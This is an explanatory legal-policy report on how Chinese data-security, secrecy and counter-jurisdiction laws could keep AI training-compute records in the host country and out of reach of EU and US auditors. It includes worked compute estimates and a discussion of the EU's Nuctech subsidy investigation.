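# Blocking statutes and data-export restrictions that keep AI training records in the host country

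## What an auditor needs from an offshore training run, and which laws can withhold it

A blocking statute forbids people under a state's jurisdiction to comply with certain foreign demands. A data-export restriction makes sending certain data abroad conditional on an approval, an assessment or contract terms. Legislators wrote such laws mostly with lawsuits, state secrets and personal data in mind, but the wording can be broad enough to cover the records of an AI training run. When a developer trains a large model in a foreign data center, most of the evidence stays in the host state, the country where the data center stands. The requesting authority (a regulator, a court or an appointed auditor) is in another country and cannot simply enter the data center and collect it.

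Offshore training runs are common. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that around 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so a European regulator must expect much of its evidence to be abroad. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, trains on rented computing power and prioritizes overseas providers, according to a person with knowledge of its operations who spoke to The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

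The figure an authority is most likely to check is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Lawmakers use it as a rough proxy for what a model can do because a developer can estimate it before training starts and it rises with the money spent. The proxy has weakened as developers put more computation into later stages of a model's life, but legal duties still depend on it, so a developer can gain by misreporting it. Erben and colleagues distinguish a developer that reports too low a figure from one that never declares the run.

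Several laws now give authorities a reason to ask about training runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission guidelines, 2025). California's SB 53 applies to developers of models above 10^26 operations. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and carries a maximum penalty of $1 million (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). New York's RAISE Act applies the same threshold from 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside audits from 2028.

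All of these duties fall on the developer, but another company often runs the foreign data center and has its own obligations to the host state.

### The compute formula and the records behind it

The European Commission accepts a simple estimate based on hardware:

**training compute = chips × rated speed × utilization × time**

Rated speed is the maximum number of operations per second that a chip could perform. Utilization is the average share of that speed that the chips achieve over the run. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. Each term requires different records, which different companies hold.

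| Term | Records that prove it | Usual holder | Usual place of storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Invoices, serial-number inventories, rack plans | Chip vendor, cloud provider, landlord of the building | Sales records at the vendor's head office; inventories and plans in the host state |
| Rated speed | Vendor's data sheet; job settings that fix the number format | Vendor, developer | Data sheet in public; settings on the cluster and often in the developer's code archive at home |
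| Utilization | Chip and network telemetry; training logs of tokens processed per second | Cloud provider, developer | Monitoring servers in or near the data center; sometimes a copy on the developer's own systems |
| Time | Job logs, access logs, bills | Cloud provider, developer | Logs in the data center; bills in the provider's central accounts |
| Cross-check | Electricity and cooling data | Utility, landlord | Host state |

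The last column describes common practice, which a contract can change. A developer that owns its data center holds nearly everything itself. One that rents may have only a bill and its own training logs, while the cloud provider keeps the telemetry. Without the host state's help, an outsider can establish mostly the first half of the formula, because the vendor knows how many chips it shipped and the rating is public. Utilization is hard to establish, and duration is only somewhat easier.

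An auditor also has to check which utilization figure it receives. Many monitoring dashboards show the percentage of time a chip was busy, but the formula uses the operations the chip performed as a share of the maximum on its data sheet. A chip can be busy all day while performing well under half of that maximum. Calculating the share requires either throughput logs and the model's architecture, or low-level counters from the chips.

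An auditor can also estimate total training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. For some dense language models (those that use all their parameters for every token), it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A developer can supply both numbers from its home office without accessing a server abroad. This helps where foreign law blocks access to the logs, but the auditor then has to trust the developer's figures. Erben and colleagues recommend comparing the two estimates and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. They acknowledge that the comparison would not catch fraudulent reporting, since the same company supplies both sets of inputs, and that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

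### A worked example with 35,000 chips

The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* permits two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. This is a convenient size for an example and does not imply that either company has carried out a training run of that size.

*NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a specification page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, rates each chip at 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. NVIDIA lists 360×10^15 for a rack of 72 chips, or 5×10^15 each, probably because its figure assumes sparsity, a hardware feature that skips certain zeros in the calculation. Vendors often include sparsity in headline figures, but ordinary training does not benefit from it, so the lower number is the right one here. The example also counts each graphics processor as one chip.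 People in the industry sometimes use "GB300" for a module with two of them, and counting those modules as chips would double every total below.

Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds. At full rated speed the cluster would perform 35,000 × 2.5×10^15 × 2,592,000, or about 2.3×10^26 operations. No real run reaches full speed, and the result depends on how far short it falls:

| Utilization | Training in 16-bit format | Training in 8-bit format |
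|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5×10^25 FLOP | 9.1×10^25 FLOP |
| 50% | 1.1×10^26 FLOP | 2.3×10^26 FLOP |
| Level at which the run passes 10^26 | 44% | 22% |

The missing logs hardly matter for the European threshold of 10^25. The 16-bit run passes it at a utilization of about 4.4%, so the chip count and the dates are enough. The result depends on the logs for the American state thresholds of 10^26, because a developer's claim of 20% utilization would put the run below them, while 50% on the same chips over the same month would put it above. The European Commission assumes 50% in its illustrations where it needs a figure. An authority that adopted this default would put the run over 10^26, and the developer could rebut that only with logs that foreign law may prevent it from producing.

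SemiAnalysis rates the same chip at 5×10^15 operations per second in an 8-bit format, twice its 16-bit speed, and under the Commission's guidelines every operation counts equally whatever its precision. An auditor therefore needs the job settings as well as the telemetry. The guidelines also allow a 30% error in the developer's estimate, which is generous by accounting standards but far narrower than the gap between 20% and 50%.

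Electricity data are of limited help. SemiAnalysis estimates that each chip draws about 2.12 kilowatts, including cooling and supporting equipment, or roughly 74 megawatts for the cluster and 53 gigawatt-hours over the month. A utility bill near that level would confirm that the machines were running hard, but not whether they reached 35% or 50% of their rated speed, because a chip still uses considerable power while waiting for data. The parameter formula does not narrow the estimate either, because the token count it requires also comes from the developer's files. For a dense model with one trillion parameters, the two 16-bit totals correspond to about 7.6 trillion and 19 trillion training tokens.

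Outside evidence is sometimes enough. Even at full speed, 35,000 of these chips need about 13 days to reach 10^26 operations in 16-bit training. If the lease lasted ten days and the auditor can confirm that training was 16-bit, the run used fewer than 10^26 operations and the auditor doesn't need the telemetry.

### One large run or many small ones

If the auditor learns that average utilization was 50%, it can calculate that the cluster performed 1.1×10^26 operations in the month, but the legal thresholds apply to individual models. The operator could have used that total to train a single model above the American thresholds. It could also have trained ten models of 1.1×10^25 operations each, all above the European threshold but below the American ones, or twenty-five models below both the European and American thresholds. Or it could have trained nothing and spent the month answering users'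 queries with finished models.

Cloud providers can see whether one customer had tens of thousands of chips on a fast common network for weeks, which suggests a large run. But Erben and colleagues note that these data give only an upper bound on the size of a customer's run. To learn more than that, an auditor needs job logs that record which chips worked together, on what and for how long.

The logs also matter because not every operation counts toward the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the computation used to generate non-public synthetic training data, including samples it discarded, but may leave out model evaluations and failed experiments whose results it discarded. If an American state counted the same way and 15% of the month's computation went to such excluded tasks, the total would fall from 1.1×10^26 to 9.6×10^25, below the threshold,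 but only job-level records could support that deduction.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several clusters of, for example, 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out one large run. Seven such clusters would match the 35,000 chips above, and if each were in a different country, an auditor would face seven sets of disclosure rules, and one refusal could leave a gap in the total. How much this matters depends on the size of the gap. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of compute accounting in which a data center documents its chips' activities until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The example cluster had 25.2 million chip-hours in the month, and a 16-bit run of 10^26 operations at 50% utilization needs about 22.2 million. The operator could therefore rule out such a run by proving that just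 over 3 million chip-hours went to other work. To rule out an 8-bit run, it would have to account for about 14 million. An auditor can therefore work with partial logs if it can trust them.

Power readings are also a poor substitute. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to classify a chip's activity from its power consumption when the operator is a state able to disguise that activity. A commercial audit would not normally face such a capable operator, so classification may well be easier in simpler cases.

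### Who receives the data, what they are, and where they stay

Host states can keep these records from an auditor under laws that apply in quite different circumstances, so it helps to identify the relevant law before concluding that a record is unavailable.

Whether a blocking statute forbids a disclosure depends more on who receives the file than on what it contains. A cloud provider may be allowed to send its utilization logs to the developer's head office but break the law by giving the same logs to a foreign regulator. The regulator can instead ask the head office for its copy. Whether that works depends on whether the statute also covers that copy, and on whether the developer has staff or assets in the host state that it does not want to put at risk.

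Secrecy laws and data-export restrictions depend on the kind of data. If the host state classes facility plans or power data as sensitive, the restriction can apply even when the recipient is the developer. The developer may be able to get approval, sometimes with conditions on sharing the data further. Sending the file through headquarters does not avoid such a restriction, because the transfer to headquarters is itself regulated. Remote viewing may not avoid it either, as some regimes treat access from abroad as an export.

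A data-localization rule requires a company to keep certain data, or a copy of them, inside the country. It does not by itself stop the company from sending another copy abroad, though companies and commentators sometimes speak as if it did. The operator can leave the original on a server in the host state, send a duplicate to the auditor and comply in full. The result changes if the law says that the data may be stored *only* in the country, or if a separate export restriction covers the same records. An auditor should therefore check whether either applies before accepting "localization" as a reason for refusal. In practice, localization alone guarantees that the host state has a copy within reach of its own police and courts, and it may lead a company to keep no other.

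One file can fall under all three kinds of law. A log that names customers and shows the load on a sensitive facility might have to stay in the country, need approval before it leaves, and still be barred from going to a foreign regulator after approval.

### Why a host state might refuse

A host country may withhold training records for security reasons rather than to protect the developer, since the records can be useful to a foreign intelligence service. Access logs identify staff and customers, and facility plans show where a site's power and cooling are vulnerable. China's internet regulator acted on a related fear when it sent officials to the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot over accusations that the two firms had routed user data to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data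 leaks*. Beijing was reportedly worried that military, policing and corporate information had reached the United States. The case concerns users' prompts, not training records, but the same reasoning would easily extend to a cluster with government customers.

A host state may also withhold records to protect trade secrets. Detailed job logs reveal how a developer divides its computation between stages of training and how efficiently its engineers use the hardware, and competitors would pay for both. The EU recognizes this concern in its own procedure, which requires the Commission to keep business secrets confidential. A host state may still doubt that a foreign agency will protect a local firm's secrets as carefully as its own.

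Sovereignty is a more formal objection. Collecting evidence is an official act, and states generally expect foreign officials to ask before doing it on their territory. To the host state, an auditor appointed under a foreign law looks much like a foreign official. A government that gets no comparable access abroad also has little reason to grant it at home. American policy is a new grievance. The Business Times reported that a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences in order to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centers. A Chinese developer that hands over its offshore records might be giving Washington evidence for cutting off its access to those chips.

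The case for secrecy is strong for floor plans and access logs but rather weak for a single utilization percentage. However, the percentage is of little use to a skeptical auditor without the logs behind it, and those logs are sensitive. Cryptographic techniques that prove a figure without disclosing the logs aim to solve this problem.

### No refused compute audit so far

As of early December 2026, no company or host state is publicly known to have refused an audit of AI training compute by citing a blocking statute, an export restriction or a localization rule.

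This is weak evidence of how strong such laws are, because hardly anyone has yet asked for the records. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests dealt with safety and security, including outside evaluations of models, and the other with copyright and summaries of training data. Published accounts of the requests do not mention compute. The Commission has the legal power to ask about it, since the AI Act requires developers to document the computation, training time and energy used for a model and lets the Commission demand that documentation. An open letter to EU leaders, summarized in November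 in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complained that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, including those about compute use.

The first conflict could well involve China. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed to TVN24 that Chinese firms were among the recipients of the August requests (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary, already describes the country's developers as caught between EU compliance and export limits at home, though it discusses limits on model weights (the numbers that make up a finished model), not training records. For now, the closest tests of what a host state can withhold come from disputes involving subsidies, company accounts, lawsuits and chip exports, in which authorities asked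 for other kinds of records and were sometimes refused.

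## China's data, secrecy and counter-jurisdiction laws

No Chinese statute deals specifically with AI training records. An operator in mainland China that receives a foreign request for them must follow general laws on data, secrecy and espionage and, since April 2026, two decrees of the State Council, China's cabinet. This affects both foreign developers that rent chips in China and Chinese developers that train at home and offer the model abroad, because both are offshore runs to a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento. A data center in Hong Kong is in a different position. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners, treats Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as separate jurisdictions where the mainland's cybersecurity laws do not apply.

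### Article 36 of the Data Security Law

The broadest rule is Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021. It forbids organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. In the English version by DigiChina, a Stanford University project (*Translation*, 2021), the law defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form", which covers printed floor plans as well as server logs. The article has no exception for harmless or purely technical records. Chen (2025) discusses it under the heading of blocking statutes in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*.

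Under Article 48 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021, official English text), an unapproved disclosure carries a warning and a possible fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine rises to between 1 million and 5 million yuan, and the authorities may suspend the business or revoke its licence. They can also fine the individuals responsible, by up to 500,000 yuan in serious cases.

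A fine of five million yuan (roughly $700,000) is less than the maximum under California's SB 53 and far less than the EU's, so a developer that compared only the fines might choose to break Chinese law. But a separate operator often holds the logs. That operator has staff in China and could lose its Chinese licence, while the foreign fine falls on the developer.

### Regulators, safety institutes and private auditors

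The law does not define "law-enforcement body". Zhou, Li and Chen (2021), in *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?*, read the term literally, as covering courts and any executive-branch agency, such as the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC supervises companies, demands documents and seeks penalties. The European Commission's AI Office has much the same powers over model developers, so on this reading it is a law-enforcement body too. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, is clearly one as well.

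The wording is harder to apply to a safety institute. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but cannot fine a developer or compel it to produce records, so a company that gave it logs would seem to fall outside the literal wording. However, the institute is part of a government department, and a Chinese official might well ask who else receives its findings.

The wording covers private auditors less clearly, but hiring one may not solve the problem. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) suggests that the restriction may extend to foreign parties collecting evidence for civil disputes. Zhou and colleagues advise companies to assess at the outset whether a foreign authority is likely to become involved. If it is, they think the company still needs approval before the authority receives the data, even if the data left China earlier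 for another purpose. Being private therefore makes little difference for an auditor that must file its working papers with a regulator. An auditor that reports only a conclusion, such as "below 10^26 operations", has a better argument that the restriction does not apply, though no known case tests it.

The law also appears to cover voluntary disclosure. Two earlier drafts regulated only data that a foreign authority had requested. The final text dropped that condition, and Zhou and colleagues infer that a company needs approval even when it volunteers the data or makes a routine financial filing to the SEC. By the same logic, a developer would need approval to send the European Commission the required notice that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, if the notice contains data stored in China. Actual enforcement is probably less strict than this reading suggests. Chinese companies listed in New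 York have continued to file accounts since 2021, so the authorities evidently tolerate or approve some summary reporting, though they might treat raw logs differently.

### Where the file is and who hands it over

Article 36 applies to data stored in mainland China, regardless of where they were generated. If a Chinese developer trains in Malaysia and copies the logs to a server in Beijing, the article covers only the Beijing copy. Zhou and colleagues consider that data generated in China but collected and stored directly abroad are generally outside the article. If a cluster in Inner Mongolia streamed its telemetry straight to the developer's monitoring server in Singapore, Article 36 would not cover the Singapore copy, though other rules may govern the stream.

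Remote collection is less safe. When a foreign parent company downloads job logs from a server in China and gives them to its home regulator, Zhou and colleagues expect its Chinese subsidiary to be exposed to liability if the subsidiary controls the server or knowingly helps with the disclosure. They call the risk uncertain if the parent controls the system and acts alone. That must be rare in a working data center, since someone local usually manages the accounts and maintains the machines.

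It is easier to decide where the logs will be kept before a training run than to move them afterwards. Zhou and colleagues note that Chinese data law does not prohibit a company from relocating its servers to avoid the approval process, as long as it follows localization and security-assessment rules. A sudden relocation after a foreign authority has asked for the logs would look much worse than one made beforehand.

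### Approvals under Article 36

A company that wants to comply with both Chinese law and a foreign demand for data can ask for approval, but Article 36 does not name the approving authority or set a deadline. Zhou and colleagues expected implementing rules soon after the law appeared, and advised applicants to cut the data to what was necessary, filter out sensitive material and explain why disclosure would not harm national security. The closest precedent they describe is the International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law of 2018, which contains a similar ban for criminal proceedings. Companies applied under it both formally and informally, although it had no penalties for those that did not apply.

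No public tally shows how many Article 36 applications the authorities have granted or how long each one took. A foreign regulator can also send its request to a Chinese counterpart, because the article's first sentence provides for official requests under treaties or the principle of reciprocity. China's assistance treaties deal mainly with court proceedings and crime. A request to check a developer's training compute fits neither well, so it would probably depend on reciprocity and on relations between the two countries at the time. An auditor with a fixed deadline may not get an answer in time.

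### Personal information, state secrets and espionage

Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law similarly bars companies from giving personal information stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval. This covers access logs and the user accounts that job logs often contain. The penalties are potentially much larger, since Chambers puts the maximum for serious breaches of this law at 5% of the previous year's revenue. Removing the names deals with much of the problem, because an auditor measuring compute seldom needs to know which engineer started a job, but Article 36 still applies to the remaining records.

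A separate State Secrets Law, revised with effect from 1 May 2024, forbids taking or sending classified material abroad without approval. State bodies decide what to classify, and national or provincial secrecy offices settle doubtful cases. A commercial cluster would normally hold state secrets only if it did classified work or a government or military customer stored them there.

The 2024 revision added protection for "work secrets". These are matters that state organs and units produce or obtain in their work, and that would have some adverse effect if leaked but are not state secrets. The category is vague, and outsiders have no list to check a claim against. It clearly applies to government offices and may apply to some state-owned companies. Local governments have sponsored many Chinese computing centers, so usage figures or building plans from those centers could qualify. A private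 operator has a weaker claim, unless it received the documents from a public body.

The Counter-Espionage Law is mainly a danger to auditors who visit China, rather than those who review records from abroad. The revision in force since 1 July 2023 extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to include obtaining other documents, data, materials or items related to national security and interests, even if they are not marked as secret. The authorities can inspect electronic devices during an investigation and can bar people from leaving the country. An auditor therefore takes a risk by photographing the power supply of a building that also houses a ministry's servers.

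China has already acted against private investigators, although not over AI. The authorities raided the American due-diligence firm Mintz Group in 2023 and fined it $1.5 million, reportedly over work on Xinjiang supply chains, according to Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026). The fine was based on the Statistics Law, which few foreign auditors would have thought to check. In August 2026, the commerce ministry barred organizations in China from dealing with several American entities, including the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group that runs a factory-audit program, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). The ministry accused the alliance of assisting US sanctions related to Xinjiang. On the same day, another agency suspended certain factory inspections by US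 certification bodies. These measures targeted organizations that Beijing linked to American trade restrictions, so they are weak evidence of how it would treat an auditor with no such link. An auditor checking chips for Washington would resemble the targeted organizations much more closely.

### What may leave without an assessment

The rules are much looser when the recipient is not a foreign authority. In March 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued its Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows, which let data that are neither personal nor "important" leave the country without a security assessment, a standard contract or a certification. A company need not seek an assessment for data on the ground that they are important unless a regulator or regional authority has told it that they are or has published a classification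 that says so. In most cases, then, an operator can send utilization logs to the developer's head office abroad without seeking approval.

The same provisions exempt transfers of ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people a year, unless the operator runs critical infrastructure. A data center's visitor list would normally fall under this limit. Face scans or fingerprints collected at the doors would not qualify, because Chinese law treats them as sensitive. Transferring even a small amount of sensitive data generally requires a standard contract or certification.

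Article 31 of the Data Security Law separately subjects exports of important data to security rules, and the company must apply to the Cyberspace Administration for an assessment. The regulator has 45 working days from the date it accepts the application, but can extend this. The National People's Congress text sets a maximum fine of 10 million yuan for unlawfully exporting important data in serious cases, twice the maximum for an unapproved disclosure to a foreign authority. An operator that sent important data directly to a foreign regulator could break both Article 31 and Article 36, which requires approval for such disclosures. Passing the security assessment would not supply that approval.

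### Who decides which training records are important

Under Article 21 of the Data Security Law, regions and government departments draw up catalogues of important data. Chambers describes important data as data whose field, region, precision or scale means that a compromise could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. The industry ministry supervises data security in telecommunications and information technology, so it is the body most likely to classify a data center's logs. Energy regulators have a stronger interest in the center's electricity data.

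No known published catalogue lists AI training logs as a class. Under the general definition, a record that a cluster averaged 42% utilization in May is hard to call important, since its leak would embarrass the developer more than it would endanger the public. A map of the substations that supply several large data centers is easier to classify as important. Scale also matters. One building's chip count may be commercially confidential, but a foreign government could learn something about national capacity from a register of every advanced chip in a province.

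A data center faces stricter storage and export rules if it is designated critical information infrastructure, meaning a system whose failure or data leaks could seriously harm security or the economy. Sectors that may include such infrastructure are telecommunications, information services and energy, among others. Chambers notes that the authorities make the designation, not the operators. An operator of designated infrastructure must store personal information and important data in China. It may export them only for a genuine business need and after passing an assessment, and it cannot use the exemption for small volumes of personal information.

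National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026) describes rules in force since 20 August 2026 that require companies holding important data to assess their data risks at least once a year and submit the report within 20 working days of completing it. Official commentary gives AI model training as an example of a change that might justify an additional assessment. The reports go to Chinese regulators, including the security authorities, and the rules give foreign auditors no right of access. The reports could still help an auditor question how an operator classifies its data. If an operator refuses to export its job logs because they are important data, the auditor can ask whether the operator declared them as such in its last annual report. The operator may decline to answer, but an honest one would have a dated record of the declaration.

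### Decree 835 and improper foreign measures

The Data Security Law applies when a foreign authority is about to receive data stored in China. Decree No. 835, published on 13 April 2026, applies once the government has decided that a particular foreign measure is improper. Mondaq's *China’s Counter-Sanctions Measures* distinguishes the decree from the commerce ministry's 2021 blocking rules, which mainly address foreign sanctions on Chinese trade with third countries. The decree also covers cross-border investigations, requests for evidence and data disclosure, so it is much more relevant to an AI audit.

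Article 6 of the *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Xinhua, 2026) puts the Ministry of Justice in the lead when it and other agencies assess a foreign measure. They consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the conduct has an appropriate link to the foreign state, whether the measure harms China's interests or its citizens and organizations, and any other relevant factor. Organizations and individuals may propose a case. A Chinese developer that does not want to hand over its logs can therefore ask its own government to make disclosure unlawful, and later tell the foreign regulator that Chinese law forbids it to comply.

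A demand for training records would be arguable under the second factor. If the developer sells its model in Europe, the EU has a clear link to the model but a weaker one to a power meter in Guizhou. The ministry could accept European jurisdiction over the product but reject the method of gathering evidence. The other factors are broad enough that the ministry could justify either result.

Once the ministry identifies a measure as improper, no organization or individual may implement it or help to implement it. The ban does not depend on where the data are stored, so its wording could cover a Chinese developer's logs in Malaysia, which Article 36 does not reach. It also applies regardless of whether a private auditor is a law-enforcement body, because a company can help implement a foreign measure by giving documents to anyone who helps carry it out. The decree allows the ministry to publish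 its finding but does not require it to, so a company could in theory be dealing with an improper measure without any public notice, although punishing the company for that would be harsh.

Chinese citizens and organizations can apply for an exemption if special circumstances require them to comply with the foreign measure. Debevoise reads this group as including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies but not the foreign companies themselves. On this reading, a Chinese data center operator could apply on its own behalf, but an American developer renting its chips could not. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* reports no public example of an exemption as of August 2026.

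The government can place foreign organizations and individuals that promote or take part in an improper measure on a "malicious entity list". It can then deny them visas, freeze their assets in China, fine them and forbid anyone in China to give them data. The restrictions can extend to companies that a listed party controls or helps to run. Being listed is a much greater threat to an audit firm with a Shanghai office than a fine under the Data Security Law, because the firm could lose the rest of its Chinese business over one assignment for a foreign regulator.

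The ministry can also issue a prohibition order. A later Jones Day article on Mondaq says these orders apply to all persons in China, whereas CMS reads them as applying to specific organizations or individuals. Article 13 supports CMS's reading, since it provides for orders against those who have implemented or assisted an improper measure. Violating an order can lead to fines of an unstated amount, exclusion from public procurement, and limits on trade, travel and cross-border data transfers. Violators can also face criminal liability if their conduct is a crime under other law.

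Chinese companies and citizens can also sue. If an operator disclosed a Chinese developer's logs under an improper foreign measure, the developer could claim damages from the operator in a Chinese court. A commentary on Mondaq cites a published 2024 case in which a Chinese claimant recovered money that a foreign counterparty had withheld because of US sanctions. Loss from disclosed logs would be harder to prove than the unpaid contract debt in that case.

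The decree also leaves data security, export control and judicial assistance to any special provisions in other laws. Debevoise reads this as meaning that those laws prevail, while CMS expects them to apply in parallel. The difference matters to an operator that has obtained approval under Article 36 and then learns that the Ministry of Justice has declared the foreign investigation improper. The operator would be unwise to send the logs without asking the ministry again.

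By August 2026, the ministry had made two announcements, both against EU subsidy investigations, and had issued no public prohibition order or malicious-entity listing. Debevoise noted in April that China had used its older countermeasures relatively rarely. The pace has increased, however. The Jones Day article counts 67 additions to the separate Unreliable Entity List in 2025, up from three in 2024. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026) reports that US agencies warned American companies on 30 November 2026 about the legal risks of six State Council decrees, and that China's commerce ministry rejected the warning the next day.

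### Decree 834 and supply-chain questions

Decree No. 834, published on 7 April 2026, concerns industrial and supply-chain security. Article 13 forbids collecting supply-chain information in China, through investigations or other means, in ways that violate Chinese laws, regulations or rules. Because the ban depends on a violation of other laws, it appears narrower than the general ban on audits that some companies feared. The Mondaq commentary concludes that the article only refers to existing law and creates no separate prohibition. The German law firm Gleiss Lutz agrees, but warns that companies collecting data to meet foreign legal requirements should expect closer scrutiny.

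The text supports this reading, so if a chip inventory was lawful to collect on 6 April, Article 13 did not make it unlawful the next day. The article may still have a considerable practical effect, because suppliers can now cite it when they refuse to answer a questionnaire. Debevoise thinks it would probably cover unapproved audits for the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, a US import ban. Jones Day considers it aimed mainly at malicious collection, such as gathering material for foreign sanctions. Asking who sold a cluster's chips, through which intermediary and under which export licence is close to that kind of collection, unlike asking how many chips the cluster contains.

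### The rules applied to each record

The table below covers records stored in mainland China. Giving any of them to a foreign regulator would require approval under Article 36. The second column lists additional rules, the third covers transfers to the developer's own office abroad, and the last describes a smaller disclosure that would still help an auditor.

| Record | Additional rules to check | Transfer to the developer abroad | Smaller disclosure |
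|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Decree 834 if the inventory reveals suppliers; important-data catalogues | Usually free for one site | Number of chips by model and month |
| Job logs | Personal information; secrecy if the state is a customer | Usually free once personal data are removed | Duration, chips and utilization for each job |
| Power data | Important-data catalogues, especially for grid information | Usually free for one building's bills | Monthly electricity total |
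| Facility plans | State and work secrets; important data; espionage risk during visits | Doubtful for power and security layouts | Rack count without a floor plan |
| Access logs | Personal information | Free in small volumes, except for sensitive data | Coded identities and times |

Chip counts can be harder to obtain from abroad for a developer in China than for one elsewhere. If the developer used Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, Huawei's sales records are probably in China too, so the same laws would cover records of the chip count and of the other terms in the compute formula.

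The gap between what a company may do internally and what it may tell a regulator is largest for job logs. Zhou and colleagues recommend sending only highly summarized information abroad for internal reporting. That protects the Chinese entity, but the developer's foreign office then lacks the detail an auditor would need to check the summary.

Facility plans are the records most likely to stay in China, but an auditor measuring training compute can often do without them. Withholding them therefore hinders the audit much less than withholding job logs.

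If the Ministry of Justice declared a foreign compute audit improper under Decree 835, even the smaller disclosures in the table would become risky, because the ban on assistance applies regardless of how sensitive a record is. A foreign developer could still release the copy it held abroad, but if it had Chinese staff, customers or chip suppliers, it would have to consider what the Chinese government could do to them.

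## Nuctech and JD.com: the EU asks for data held in China

China's Ministry of Justice has declared two EU investigations improper under Decree 835, one into Nuctech, a Chinese maker of body and luggage scanners, and the other into the online retailer JD.com. Both fall under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since July 2023 and lets the Commission investigate companies that compete in the EU with financial help from governments outside it. Neither investigation involves AI, but the Nuctech dispute began with a request for files on a server in China, where a European regulator would also find many AI training logs. EU judges have already ruled provisionally on that dispute.

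### The request for mailboxes

In April 2024, Commission officials spent four days inspecting Nuctech's subsidiaries in Poland and the Netherlands. Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*, a legal blog post, describes these as the first "dawn raids" under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation. The officials asked for the contents of several employees' mailboxes. The subsidiaries replied that the employees were Chinese citizens whose emails were stored on the parent company's servers in China, according to the EU General Court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024).

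The Commission then asked for a legal hold, which requires a company to preserve records during a dispute. On 8 May it told the subsidiaries to make the mailboxes available by the next stage of the inspection, later set for 27 May. The subsidiaries went to court on 29 May. They relied on Articles 31 and 36 of the Data Security Law and on China's rules on personal information and state secrets, and said that the group faced EU penalties for refusing and Chinese penalties for complying. *Case T-284/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) records that they asked the court to annul the inspection decision, the legal hold and the request for data in China.

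A legal hold could matter more for a training run than for emails, because operators often overwrite detailed chip telemetry after a short time. A hold also requires less of the host state, since the data stay where they are and Article 36 does not forbid a company from keeping them. A regulator that expects a long dispute over access could ask for a hold first, although a Decree 835 order might prevent a Chinese company from agreeing even to a hold.

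### The General Court's order of 12 August 2024

The subsidiaries also asked the General Court to suspend the Commission's demands until it decided the main case. They had to show an arguable case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm, and the court's president, Marc van der Woude, could also weigh the interests on each side. He ruled against them on all three points.

Under EU competition law, the Commission can act against conduct anywhere in the world if it has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. Van der Woude applied the same test to foreign subsidies. He reasoned that the Commission must also be able to request information from companies outside the EU, or it could not find out whether they had broken the rules. If the Commission lacked that power, he added, companies in the EU would have an incentive to store their data abroad.

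States often accept that another country may regulate foreign conduct that affects its market, but they are more likely to object when it collects evidence on their territory. Under the regulation, according to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission needs the other country's cooperation to carry out a physical inspection there. Nuctech argued that the Commission was still extending its powers into China. The Commission's best answer is that it sent nobody to China and only asked companies in Poland and the Netherlands for emails that their own staff used. Which description is more accurate depends largely on whether those companies could open the emails themselves.

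Nuctech offered little evidence on this point. The subsidiaries did not explain why they had no access to the data, and they did not claim that laptops connected to the Chinese servers could not reach it. They argued that their parent had to answer because the data were in China. Van der Woude was not persuaded that Chinese law prevented companies established in the EU from responding.

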